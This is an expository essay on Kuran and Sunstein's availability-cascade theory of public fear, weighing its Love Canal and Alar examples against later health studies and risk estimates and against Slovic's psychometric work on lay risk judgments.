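# Error or values? The dispute over Sunstein's account of public fear, from Love Canal and Alar to AI

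## What did Kuran and Sunstein say about Love Canal and Alar?

An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which a belief seems more plausible because people voice it more often in public. The term comes from *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They complained that government in the United States spends heavily on small dangers that frighten people while larger ones get little attention. Two of their leading examples were the chemical waste at Love Canal, in New York State, and a 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples.

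Other risk scholars, including the psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Dan Kahan, hold that alarm of this kind often expresses values. People care about who imposes a danger, who has to bear it and whether anyone can control it, and a count of expected deaths leaves these concerns out. If these critics are right, calling a scare a mass mistake is misleading, and officials who resist public alarm may be ignoring something that citizens have good reason to care about. The same question of error or values now arises about public concern over artificial intelligence.

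### How a cascade builds

Kuran and Sunstein's theory starts with how individuals judge risk. People use the availability heuristic, which means they judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of the article's examples, someone with several acquaintances who have AIDS will tend to overestimate how common the disease is, while someone who knows nobody with it will tend to underestimate. Kuran and Sunstein treat this as a case of bounded rationality, which means reasoning with limited time, information and mental capacity. People reasoning under these limits rely on rules of thumb that mislead them in predictable ways.

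A rule of thumb can explain why one person misjudges a danger, but not why millions misjudge it in the same direction within a few months. Kuran and Sunstein add two social processes to explain the shared error.

In an informational cascade, people with little information of their own adopt a belief because others appear to hold it. The article describes a chain of five acquaintances, from Ames to Entin, each of whom comes to believe that a waste dump is dangerous because the earlier ones seem to believe it. Such a chain needs little evidence, as a numerical example shows. Suppose six neighbours say in turn whether a site is dangerous, and danger and safety are equally likely at the outset. Each neighbour has one private clue, such as a smell in the cellar or a remark from a doctor, and such clues are right two times in three. Each hears the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them,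 and goes with the weight of the evidence. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the neighbour follows the private clue.

| Neighbour | Private clue | Evidence the neighbour can count | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Danger | One clue for danger | Dangerous |
| Ben | Danger | Two clues for danger | Dangerous |
| Carla | Safe | Two for danger, one for safety | Dangerous |
| Dev, then Ellen, then Frank | Safe | Two for danger, one for safety | Dangerous |

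A clue of this quality doubles the odds of whatever it points to. After Ana and Ben have spoken, the odds of danger are four to one. Carla's clue halves them to two to one, so Carla still thinks danger is more likely and says so. Dev can work out that Carla would have said "dangerous" with either clue, so Carla's verdict gives Dev no new evidence. Dev faces the same calculation as Carla, and so do Ellen and Frank.

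All six declare the site dangerous, although four of the six clues pointed to safety. Anyone who pooled the clues would have put the odds at four to one in favour of safety. If the site is harmless, the first two clues will both mislead one time in nine, so the bad luck that started this is not rare.

Nobody in this chain has been foolish. Kuran and Sunstein say there is "nothing irrational" about joining an informational cascade, since people who know little about a hazard can gain by letting others guide them. Readers who take the theory to mean that the public is stupid tend to miss this. Kuran and Sunstein also describe confidence in a claim as growing with the number of people who appear to believe it, but they don't dwell on a complication. A perfectly rational neighbour's confidence should stop growing after Ben, because everyone from Carla onwards is only following. If Frank hears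 five people repeat the claim and counts them as five pieces of evidence, he is making a mistake, though a very natural one.

The result is also easy to change. If Carla had mentioned her clue as well as her verdict, Dev would have counted two clues on each side, gone with his own and said "safe". Ellen and Frank would have said the same.

The second process is a reputational cascade, in which people voice or tolerate a belief to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. Suppose that Carla has seen test results and feels sure that the site is harmless, but Ana and Ben have begun to call doubters callous. Carla nods along, and Dev takes her nod as one more honest opinion and becomes alarmed. Carla's response to social pressure has misinformed Dev, and in this way each process feeds the other. Kuran had written at length about such behaviour before 1999, and the article uses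 two terms from that work: "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants and "knowledge falsification" for misstating what one believes. Officials can also do this in advance, expressing concern about a spill they think is harmless to avoid looking weak on the environment later.

Kuran and Sunstein do not call this irrational either. They say that caring about one's reputation is normal and that complete indifference to it would be a mark of sociopathy.

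The availability heuristic links the two processes in a loop. Each expression of alarm, sincere or not, adds to the stories in circulation. People use those stories to estimate the danger, so their estimates rise and more of them speak up. Doubters hear fewer doubts from others and begin to wonder whether they have overlooked something obvious. Some join in and the rest go quiet. Kuran and Sunstein call this silencing an "unavailability cascade" and say it necessarily accompanies an availability cascade.

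The process requires that most people lack reliable information of their own and that people differ in how readily they respond to others, so that some move early and others late. It stops when nobody gains any more by changing what they say in public. Where it stops depends a good deal on how it began, so the same facts can leave the public calm or frightened. One example in the article is nuclear power, which is widely accepted in France and widely feared in the United States.

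Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people or groups who understand how availability cascades work and try to start them to advance an agenda, whether selfish or altruistic. Their examples include companies that publicise outlandish damages awards to win limits on lawsuits, and environmental groups that invoke Three Mile Island, the site of a 1979 nuclear accident. Kuran and Sunstein grant that many of these campaigners, perhaps most, believe what they say, because campaigners use the availability heuristic like everyone else and spend much of their time among people who share the fear.

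### Love Canal

Love Canal was a disused channel running into the Niagara River. From 1942 to 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there. The company covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the Niagara Falls Board of Education for $1. A neighbourhood of more than 200 houses grew up there, with a school and a playground on the line of the old canal.

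In 1976, after several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed. State officials identified it as a major source of an insecticide found in Lake Ontario fish, and the local press began reporting burnt children, sickening smells and black sludge. The authorities ordered tests but did little to reassure anyone. The tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. Early in 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed those findings but reported that the levels were not threatening.

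That June, Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, noticed the newspaper stories. She organised a petition, went door to door with what became a set speech, and became president of the Love Canal Homeowners Association. Kuran and Sunstein present her as the episode's leading availability entrepreneur. The local health department answered the campaign with figures from controlled studies that had found no evidence of leukaemia, but it did not explain them, and they meant nothing to frightened parents. Gibbs urged residents to report every suspected symptom to doctors and officials, even an increase in pimples.

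In early August 1978 the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared a public health emergency. He called the site a "great and imminent peril", told residents to stay out of their basements and eat nothing from their gardens, and sought to temporarily relocate twenty-five pregnant women and children under two. Residents who would be left behind asked why their health mattered less. Gibbs asked Whalen what the dump would do to everyone else if it could hurt pregnant women and infants.

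Kuran and Sunstein present Whalen's declaration as a response to public outcry, and it may well have been. But it was also an official finding by the state's chief health officer, and a resident who trusted him would have had reason to be frightened that week, whatever the neighbours thought.

Politicians acted quickly after that. Governor Hugh Carey was in a close race for re-election, and residents screamed at him that he was killing their children. President Jimmy Carter declared a federal emergency within days, and Carey soon agreed to move 239 of the families nearest the canal at state expense.

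The next stage matters most to the article's case. Within a few days of Carter's declaration, scientists who had re-examined the evidence began to signal that officials had overstated the danger, and Carey toned down his statements, but the fear still grew. Studies presented to Congress in early 1979 reported very high rates of miscarriage and nervous breakdown in the area. The press treated them as sound, though other researchers discredited them two years later. By then, according to the article, anyone who questioned such figures risked fierce criticism, and some doubters were accused of helping a cover-up. ABC broadcast the programme *The Killing Ground*. Gibbs and her associates decided to take two coffins, one of them child-sized, to the state capitol to stay in the news.

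In May 1980 the *New York Times* covered on its front page a leaked government study that had found chromosome abnormalities in eleven of thirty-six residents. The study was later discredited. The same month a group of residents held two EPA officials hostage at the association's headquarters, and Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. The article attributes the law in large part to publicity about Love Canal.

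Love Canal supports the informational half of the theory well. Gibbs's memoir, one of the article's main sources, describes neighbours gathering in small groups to compare air readings and worry together. They were clearly forming their beliefs from one another. The evidence for the reputational half is thinner. Kuran and Sunstein say that people at Love Canal "plainly" misrepresented what they thought and wanted, but they offer no survey comparing what residents or officials said in public with what they believed in private. Instead, they infer from the hostility sceptics met that others must have kept quiet. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how many people were pretending.

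### Alar

Kuran and Sunstein call Alar a pesticide. About one per cent of it was UDMH, a carcinogen. In January 1989 Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year study of its effects on rats and mice. The interim results showed no change in tumours among animals given moderate amounts of Alar, but more tumours among those given high levels of UDMH. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, calculated from these results that about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar would develop cancer.

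The CBS programme *60 Minutes* took up the claim. Its backdrop was a red apple overlaid with a skull and crossbones, and the presenter, Ed Bradley, introduced Alar as "the most potent cancer-causing chemical in our food supply". Newspapers, magazines and talk shows then covered it too. The actress Meryl Streep founded the group Mothers and Others for Pesticide Limits.

The NRDC had planned for this, with a strategy that closely matches the idea of an availability campaign. According to an account that the article quotes at length, the group wanted ordinary consumers, not only policy experts in Washington, to meet the message repeatedly in different media within a short time. It wanted the story to "achieve a life of its own" and keep affecting policy and shopping habits for months.

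Demand for apples collapsed. Shops took apples and apple products off their shelves, and many school lunchrooms banned them. Many frightened parents called doctors and poison-control centres, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. By the time the EPA announced its own, far lower estimate of the risk, sales had already suffered. In Washington State alone, the industry lost at least $125 million in six months, and the US Department of Agriculture set aside $15 million to buy surplus fruit. Apple growers asked Uniroyal to withdraw Alar, and the company stopped selling it in the United States before the end of the year. The growers sued the NRDC and CBS, but in 1993 a federal court ruled for CBS because the growers could not prove the broadcast false. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 1995.

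Kuran and Sunstein attribute much of this to people's concern for their reputations. Politicians don't want to seem soft on a danger to children, and officials don't want to tell worried parents to wait for more research. Some doubters therefore toned down their views or said nothing. As they did so, public statements increasingly emphasized the danger, and those who still voiced doubt had to explain why they were not indifferent to suffering.

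### When alarm is not a cascade, and when a cascade does good

The third case in the article is the crash of TWA flight 800, which killed 230 people in 1996. Here Kuran and Sunstein add a qualification that later users of the theory often drop. An availability cascade occurs only when some people's alarm causes alarm in others, who then alarm still more. If millions of people independently conclude from the same event that a risk is serious, there is no cascade, even if they are all using the availability heuristic and are all wrong.

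Alar is harder to classify by this standard than Kuran and Sunstein suggest. Parents who threw out apple juice after watching the national broadcast were reacting to the programme, and even a million of them doing so separately would not amount to a cascade. There is better evidence of a cascade in what followed, when shops and schools removed apples and gave people who had not seen the broadcast a reason to worry. Kuran and Sunstein do not try to separate these two reactions, and sales figures alone could not distinguish them.

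For Kuran and Sunstein, a fear spread by a cascade may be mistaken or well founded. They call a mistaken belief produced by the heuristic an "availability error", and they say repeatedly that cascades can do good. Their examples of social change through cascades include the struggle for black civil rights. They also discuss second-hand smoke. As long as most people regard anyone who complains about smoke as prissy, no single person can make complaining respectable, even if many are suffering in silence. A campaigner who exploits a few vivid cases may break that silence, and Kuran and Sunstein say such people perform a vital social service. Silence can also hide a real danger. If the public treats those who warn of global warming as fanatics, people who privately agree will keep quiet, and action will come late.

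The charge against the alarm at Love Canal and over Alar is that people caught the fear from each other and that the danger was small. The second claim needs its own evidence, from toxicology and epidemiology. Kuran and Sunstein knew that their examples might not hold up. They explain in a footnote that they chose cases that seemed to illustrate the pattern well, and that a reader who thinks the science justified the response in one of them is disputing that example, not the theory. That is a fair enough defence of the theory, but it also means that the theory could still be right if both of its best-known examples were wrong.

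Kuran and Sunstein also concede, in a point central to much of the later dispute, that people reasonably care about more than the number of lives at stake. They list many qualities that make a risk less acceptable, but they want those judgments to rest on an accurate view of the facts. They warn that what looks like a richer way of thinking about risk often rests on the distortions that cascades produce, though how often is an empirical question.

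### The remedies

Kuran and Sunstein wanted institutions that would slow government down while the facts came in, and that would also push it to act on serious risks that the public was ignoring. They proposed changes in all three branches:

- Congress would create a risk regulation committee, with authority over both legislation and spending, to rank dangers against one another and publicise poor priorities.
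- Agencies would submit the science behind their proposals to outside peer review, and would compare costs with benefits. The comparison would supply information and act as a brake, without dictating every decision.
- The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House unit that oversees regulation, would gain more power to set priorities and to correct popular errors in public.
- Courts would strike down rules where an agency could not plausibly show that they did more good than harm.

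They also proposed a Risk Information Site on the World Wide Web, preferably under a non-governmental body. It would give the best available probabilities for many hazards, with a simple top layer and more technical layers beneath, and would present both sides where scientists disagreed. It would also publish anonymous opinion polls beside public ones, so that readers could see how much private doubt a public consensus concealed. Such polls would have supplied the evidence of private doubt that the Love Canal account lacks.

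Kuran and Sunstein were more hesitant about laws, already passed in several states, that let food producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products. They thought such laws were at least as likely to help as to harm, but conceded that the threat of a lawsuit could silence people with genuine warnings.

Kuran and Sunstein suggest that peer review and cost-benefit analysis would have shown that the NRDC's figure for Alar was exaggerated and given officials firmer grounds for reassuring the public. They concede that the growers might have abandoned the chemical before the reviewers had finished.

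### From the article to *Laws of Fear*

Sunstein carried the argument into two books. The first, *Risk and Reason* (2002), included an abridged version of the article as a chapter, "This Month's Risk". In the book he made cost-benefit analysis the main cure for errors in thinking about risk, whereas the article had listed it as one safeguard among several. One of his first examples is a rail crash at Hatfield, England, in 2000. Afterwards about a third of rail travellers switched to the roads, which were more than ten times as dangerous, and by one estimate the extra traffic killed five people in the first thirty days. Sunstein suspected a cascade here too, since passengers had surely talked to one another about their fears. He described the book as in many ways a plea for "a large role for technocrats", but allowed that citizens may choose a rule whose costs exceed its benefits if they can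 give a reason for it. A critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that in the book Sunstein almost always tries to reduce ethical questions to scientific ones.

By then Sunstein had challenged Slovic directly in *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review essay on Slovic's work. He concluded that ordinary people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law will follow the statistical evidence instead of their judgments. That conclusion is blunter than anything in the 1999 article, where he and Kuran repeatedly defer to reflective public values.

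In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) added a psychological mechanism that the article had not named. He argued that people feeling strong emotion react to how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. In a note, he cited Gibbs's account of rising fear at Love Canal. This mechanism changes the diagnosis somewhat, because people who neglect probability hardly use an estimate of the odds at all, whereas the availability heuristic gives them a wrong estimate that better information might correct.

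The second book, *Laws of Fear* (2005), combines these ideas. In its chapter on social influences, *Fear as Wildfire*, Sunstein (2005) argued that an incident usually comes easily to mind because of other people, and that their alarm very probably plays a part when emotion makes someone neglect probability. The chapter's main example is the pair of snipers who killed ten people around Washington, D.C., in the fall of 2002 and made shopping or buying petrol feel deadly to people across the region. It also quotes President George W. Bush, who asked Americans to imagine the September 11 hijackers with weapons from Saddam Hussein, and says that environmentalists use the same approach. A companion article, Sunstein's *Precautions against What?* (2005), used the argument to criticize the precautionary principle, the idea that government should guard against possible harms before anyone has proved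 them. Since precautions create risks of their own, the principle gives no guidance by itself. Sunstein argued that when it seems to give guidance, this is often because one of the competing risks comes to mind more easily than the others.

Sunstein discussed Love Canal and Alar again in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser 2011), alongside shark attacks and terrorism, as times when government neglected probability under public pressure. He and Zeckhauser supported the general claim with experiments. In one, people read a vivid description of the cancer that arsenic in drinking water can cause, and the amount they would pay to remove the risk did not change when the risk varied tenfold.

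## Were the dangers as small as Kuran and Sunstein said?

Calling a fear exaggerated requires some idea of how large the danger was, and Kuran and Sunstein thought they had a good idea for both of their main examples. They wrote that nobody had proved the contamination of Love Canal, "assuming it occurred", ever put anyone at significant risk, and they described Alar as "a dubious or minor hazard". Later evidence supports them on some points, but in both cases they made the science sound more settled than it was.

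Kuran and Sunstein were partly comparing abandoned waste sites with larger risks. By the figures they cite, tobacco kills about 400,000 Americans a year, and poor diet and lack of exercise kill 300,000, while Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to abandoned waste sites by 1994. That comparison would hold even if Love Canal had harmed quite a few people. But they also wrote that millions of Americans had fallen for a "delusion", a stronger charge that needs evidence from Love Canal itself.

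### The evidence they had on Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein report that follow-up studies by the New York State Department of Health found no abnormal health trends among residents, and that three national bodies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, later supported this finding. Their only source for this is one page of a report on "unfounded health scares" from the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group that disputes such scares. They quote two federal agencies on the area's safety, but take both quotations from *But Is It True?* (1995), a sceptical book on environmental scares by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They also rely on Wildavsky for their account of how the 1979 health data were discredited and for most of the facts about Alar.

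Much of the article's evidence came through sceptics who were already arguing one side. That doesn't make the claims false, but at least one quotation is inaccurate. Kuran and Sunstein quote EPA as finding "no evidence of environmental contamination" at Love Canal after an exhaustive study of 6,000 samples. The wording in EPA's *Environmental Monitoring at Love Canal* (1982) is "no clear evidence". That finding applies only to pollution that had come directly from the canal, and only in the outer neighbourhood covered by the 1980 emergency order. The order left out the two rings of houses nearest the canal, which were already empty.

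EPA did find contamination in the inner ring that had probably come from the canal, so the qualifier "assuming it occurred" was unnecessary. The contamination was in the soil, shallow groundwater and basement sumps of a small number of houses. The agency also found highly contaminated sediment in storm sewers that started near the canal and in the creeks they emptied into.

EPA's results also don't show what a family beside the canal was breathing in 1977. The agency took its samples in the summer and autumn of 1980, after the city and state had surrounded the canal with drains and covered it with clay. It warned that it would be risky to infer earlier conditions, such as past air pollution, from these samples, and it did not try.

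The other federal quotation is the Department of Health and Human Services' finding that the outer area was "as habitable as the control areas with which it was compared". Kuran and Sunstein omit the finding's conditions, which were that the authorities constantly guard the canal against leaks and clean up the contaminated sewers. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the technical basis for the decision at the request of New York's two senators. In *Habitability of the Love Canal Area* (1983), it concluded that the available information was not enough to show whether the outer area was safe.

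Its main complaint was that EPA had not searched thoroughly enough to be confident when it found nothing. EPA had sampled some parts of the neighbourhood thinly, had taken too few repeat samples at each site and had not sampled in every season. It had also collected too little data from the control areas for most comparisons to mean much. For dioxin, which is toxic at very low concentrations, EPA took between 4 and 37 times as many samples per acre at three sites in Missouri as it had at Love Canal. Stoline and Cook (1986), in *A Study of Statistical Aspects of the Love Canal Environmental Monitoring Study*, also had reservations about EPA's design and statistical methods.

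The same review partly supports Kuran and Sunstein. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that nobody had clear evidence of substantial and widespread contamination in the outer area when the government declared the 1980 emergency. Their scepticism is therefore much more convincing about the 700 families whose relocation President Carter ordered in 1980 than about the 239 families nearest the canal, whom the state had agreed to move two years earlier.

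### What happened to the residents

Soil samples are indirect evidence of whether people were harmed. Many cancers take decades to appear, and when Kuran and Sunstein were writing, nobody had followed the residents for long enough to know. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) describes the earlier health studies as "largely equivocal or contradictory" and notes that none followed people beyond 1982.

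The state health department began a longer study in 1996. It started with 6,181 former residents whom the department had interviewed, directly or through their parents, between 1978 and 1982, and used official registries to trace deaths up to the end of 1996. For *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (2009), Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues checked 5,052 of these people against the state cancer registry. They compared the residents with people of the same age and sex in New York State outside New York City, and separately in Niagara County. They also compared residents with one another by when they had lived near the canal and how close to it.

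The table gives the main results for the residents compared with the rest of the state. A ratio of 1 means the residents fared the same as other people. The range shows how far chance could plausibly have moved the ratio.

| Outcome, up to 1996 | Observed | Expected (approx.) | Ratio | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All deaths | 725 | 697 | 1.04 | 0.96–1.12 |
| Deaths from heart attack | 126 | 91 | 1.39 | 1.16–1.66 |
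| Deaths from injury, including suicide | 62 | 44 | 1.41 | 1.08–1.81 |
| All cancers | 304 | 320 | 0.95 | 0.83–1.05 |
| Bladder cancer | 23 | 16 | 1.44 | 0.91–2.16 |
| Kidney cancer | 12 | 8 | 1.48 | 0.76–2.58 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with a mass poisoning. Deaths and cancers overall were close to normal, and the ranges make a large excess unlikely. The excess in heart attacks disappears when the residents are compared with their own county. Gensburg and colleagues suggest that it may reflect regional differences in death rates or in how doctors record causes of death.

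The excess of deaths from injury remained in the county comparison and was largest among women. Gensburg and colleagues could not say whether it was due to chance, an effect of chemicals on the nervous system, or stress. An effect of stress would fit Kuran and Sunstein's account well, since some of the stress came from the alarm and the relocation. But some also came from living beside a chemical dump, and the data can't separate the two.

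The bladder and kidney cancer figures deserve the most attention because other researchers have linked these cancers to chemicals like those in the canal. But the excess here is about eleven cases in all, and chance could account for it. In one comparison, people who may have had additional exposure as children had seventeen times the risk of bladder or kidney cancer. That figure rests on two cases, so it is very weak evidence.

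Gensburg and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their study. They estimate that it included about 95 per cent of the people who lived in the area in the 1970s but only 60 per cent of those who lived there in the 1960s. It left out cancers diagnosed before 1979, had no measurements of exposure from before 1978, and followed a group whose median age in 1996 was only 49. Most of these gaps would tend to hide an effect. In *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, an editorial on the mortality results, Clapp (2009) argued that the full health effects were not yet known.

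The evidence on births counts against the reassuring account. Austin and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents*, studied 1,799 births between 1960 and 1996 to 980 women from the area. Babies born while their mothers still lived there were more likely to be premature than babies elsewhere in the state, and chance would not easily explain the difference. Fewer of the children conceived there were boys than expected. Boys born between 1983 and 1996, after the relocation, had more birth defects than expected, though chance could explain that result.

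In *Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes in the Love Canal Area*, a provisional draft for the state health department, Vianna, Polan and colleagues (1980) had already proposed miscarriage and low birth weight as early signs that a mixture of buried chemicals was harming people. Two later studies found no general excess of underweight babies, but both found one among families in "wet" homes, which researchers thought lay on the routes chemicals had taken out of the canal. Austin and colleagues also report that, in blood samples from the time, people who lived closest to the canal had higher levels of two of the chemicals than those farther away.

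Kuran and Sunstein were still right about the two worst studies of the period. A panel that reviewed the biochemist Beverly Paigen's 1979 survey of residents' illnesses found it "literally impossible to interpret", according to Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later*. Gensburg and colleagues fault the 1980 chromosome study for using volunteers, having no control group and letting the laboratory know whose samples it was examining. A better-designed comparison later found no excess of chromosome damage.

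People on each side have taken the state's follow-up as support for their view. The libertarian magazine Reason took it to show that residents were not especially prone to early death, cancer or birth defects, which is fair on deaths and on cancer as a whole but too quick on births. *The Final White Wash at Love Canal*, from the Center for Health, Environment and Justice, which Lois Gibbs founded, attacked the state's methods but still cited its findings on birth defects and on kidney and bladder cancer as serious harm. Those are among the findings that chance could explain. The department had warned against overreading the results in either direction. In a 2004 update, which the Sun Journal (2004) quoted, it wrote that if it found no effect, there might be none, or "it might indicate that we could not identify one".

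It is also hard to conclude from these results that the residents were wrong, because the families moved away. The studies measure the damage from the years they spent at Love Canal, typically eight or nine, and can't show what another twenty years would have done. The residents also had to decide in 1978, when the state's health commissioner was describing their neighbourhood as a great and imminent peril and there were no long-term data to set against that. A good outcome does not prove that they misjudged the odds they faced.

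### Four figures for Alar

The dispute over Alar is almost entirely about calculation. Kuran and Sunstein misstate the NRDC's prediction. They report that it predicted cancer "by age six" in 4,700 to 6,200 preschool children, or about one in every 4,200 exposed to Alar. When the NRDC released its study, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported the estimate as 5,500 to 6,200 children who might get cancer "sometime in their lives" because of what they had eaten before the age of six. That total covered Alar and seven other pesticides.

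Getting the age wrong makes the NRDC look much more reckless than it was. Cancer is rare in small children, so hospitals could confirm or rule out thousands of extra cases among them within a few years, whereas the same number spread over seventy years would go unnoticed. Confusing the pesticides matters less, because the NRDC blamed Alar for most of the total, as the arithmetic shows. Suppose 22 million children were exposed, roughly the number of Americans under six at the time.

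| Estimate | Risk per child | Expected cases among 22 million | Multiple of one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NRDC, 1989 | 1 in 4,200 | 5,240 | 238 |
| EPA, 1989 | 1 in 111,000 | 198 | 9 |
| EPA, later | 1 in 250,000 | 88 | 4 |
| Level regulators often use | 1 in 1,000,000 | 22 | 1 |

The cases in the table are extra cancers over a lifetime. EPA's later figure works out to slightly more than one a year nationwide. Even the extra cases the NRDC estimated would be too few to detect among the millions of cancers that a group this size will develop anyway, so nobody could settle the dispute by counting patients.

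Analysts estimate how many cancers a chemical will cause by multiplying its estimated potency as a carcinogen by the amount people eat. California's environmental health office (OEHHA) still lists Alar as a carcinogen under its chemical name, daminozide. OEHHA's *Daminozide* gives a potency of 0.018, which means that a person who ate one milligram per kilogram of body weight every day for life would have an extra cancer risk of about 1.8 per cent. If risk falls in proportion to dose, a 70-kilogram adult would have an extra risk of one in a million from about four thousandths of a milligram a day. Halving either the potency or the amount eaten halves the expected number of cases. An analyst who is wrong about both can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

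The Los Angeles Times, in *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical*, reported that EPA had raised its estimate of Alar's use to 15 per cent of the apple crop, still below what some environmental and consumer groups believed. When EPA reassured the public, it said only that the risk was not unreasonably high for the time it would take to complete a cancellation, presumably a shorter period than the first six years of a child's life. Kuran and Sunstein compare the NRDC and EPA figures without stating how long an exposure each one assumes, so the gap may be partly due to different exposure periods.

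The sceptics' best argument concerns Alar's potency. Early experiments had produced tumours in mice, but the American Council on Science and Health (2009) points out that the doses were several times the maximum the animals could tolerate. A 1978 test by the National Cancer Institute found an effect too weak for EPA to use in calculating a risk. Toxicologists want high doses in such tests because they might otherwise miss a weak carcinogen, but a dose that upsets the animal's metabolism can give misleading results. Uniroyal's toxicologists thought this had happened. According to the Los Angeles Times, in *It's About Apples, and Growers' Attempt to Make Them Redder*, they said that the mice had died at half their normal life span and seemed dehydrated, and so might have drunk extra water containing the chemical. Kuran and Sunstein also cite a United Nations panel's conclusion that Alar did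 not cause cancer in mice and was not dangerous to people.

Kuran and Sunstein give the other side a single footnote. It mentions a 1998 *Washington Post* article by David Rall, a former head of the federal environmental health institute, and the paediatrician Philip Landrigan, who held that the Alar episode "was based on solid science". Rall and Landrigan's view had more support than the footnote suggests. In *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989), EPA announced that it would end all food uses at Uniroyal's request, but it still required the company to finish three cancer studies of UDMH, the breakdown product at the centre of the dispute. In a later fact sheet on daminozide, EPA kept the Group B2 classification, meaning a probable human carcinogen, but reported that neither Alar nor UDMH had been shown to cause mutations.

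Concern also began well before *60 Minutes*. According to NRDC's *All About Alar*, EPA proposed a ban after an investigation in 1984 and then retreated. Gerber had stopped accepting treated apples for baby food by 1986, and by 1989 Maine and Massachusetts had restricted them in food for infants. NRDC is defending its own record, and a baby-food company might drop a chemical purely to protect its reputation. Still, this history doesn't fit well with Kuran and Sunstein's description of EPA as joining an "alarmist bandwagon" in 1989.

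Whether the public was in error depends on the reaction. The caller who wondered about taking apple juice to a toxic waste dump was badly wrong on any of these estimates. The NRDC's number was probably far too high, and later estimates were lower, as Kuran and Sunstein would have predicted. But taking Alar off the market is easier to defend. Even EPA's lowest figure, one in 250,000, is four times the one-in-a-million level, and Kuran and Sunstein themselves call it "doubtless a nontrivial risk". Growers used the chemical to keep apples on the tree longer and improve their looks. The one-in-a-million level is a convention, though, and the true risk may have been below EPA's figure, because regulators' estimates usually err on the side of caution. Kuran and Sunstein also reply that more expensive apples might lead people to eat less fruit and so do more harm than Alar did, but they offer no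 figures.

### Does it matter if the examples are wrong?

Kuran and Sunstein say in footnote 101 that "nothing turns on the selected examples", and this is true of their account of how fear spreads. Neighbours at Love Canal learned their fears from one another whether or not the basements were dangerous, though if they were, the cascade was useful.

The footnote gives less support to the article's practical argument. To justify shielding officials from public pressure, Kuran and Sunstein need harmful cascades to be common and damaging enough to outweigh the useful ones that the shield would also weaken. Only cases can show how often cascades do harm, and Kuran and Sunstein chose theirs because the cases seemed to illustrate the pattern. The additional examples they list are not much of an independent check either, since for two of them, the defoliant Agent Orange and asbestos in schools,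 they again cite Wildavsky.

Early in the article, Kuran and Sunstein jokingly admit that they are exploiting the reader's own availability heuristic by opening with vivid stories, and add, "We plead guilty!" Later writers have used Love Canal and Alar in much the same way. The evidence suggests that both posed some danger, yet they come to mind easily as proof that the public panics over nothing.

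## What are people responding to when they call a risk serious?

Love Canal and Alar alarmed people far more than the measured dangers seem to warrant. Kuran and Sunstein attribute the difference to availability and social pressure. Paul Slovic has long argued for another explanation, that people who call something risky often mean more than that it kills a lot of people.

### Thirty hazards and four groups

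In Slovic's research programme, the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many qualities, and researchers look for the pattern behind the ratings. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein questioned forty members of the League of Women Voters, thirty college students, twenty-five members of a business and professional club called the Active Club, and fifteen professional risk assessors.

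Each person ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item scored 200 was judged twenty times as risky as the lowest. The table shows where the groups ranked five of the items, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Item | League members | Students | Active Club | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
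| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts and the League members nearly agreed on pesticides, the item closest to Alar, and the widest gap on that item was between the students and the Active Club. The famous disagreement between experts and the public is over nuclear power. Fifteen experts is also a small group to base claims on about what experts think.

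The researchers then compared the ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they found for twenty-five of the items. Some estimates were based on counts of known victims and others, such as the one for nuclear power, on uncertain inference. The experts' ratings followed the estimates so closely that the researchers concluded that experts treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay ratings correlated only moderately with the estimates.

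To test whether lay people simply had the death counts wrong, the researchers asked League members and students how many deaths they expected from each item in an average year, and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. Both groups gave nuclear power the lowest toll in an average year, although both had ranked it the riskiest item. They were worried about a disastrous year, in which almost 40 per cent expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power and over a quarter expected at least 100,000.

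The Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment, had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, and the chance of one that bad in a given year at about one in two million. So the responses reflected both values and beliefs about the facts. Many thoughtful people care more about a possible disaster than about the yearly average, and that is a matter of values. But 100,000 deaths is thirty times the official figure, which leaves out later cancer deaths, and that omission can explain only part of the gap. Disaster potential also can't explain the ratings in general, because it mattered little for most of the thirty items.

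### From many ratings to two

The same four groups also rated each item on nine qualities, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and how much they dread it. Nuclear power was rated at or near the worst end of the scale on all nine. The groups rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar and much less dreaded.

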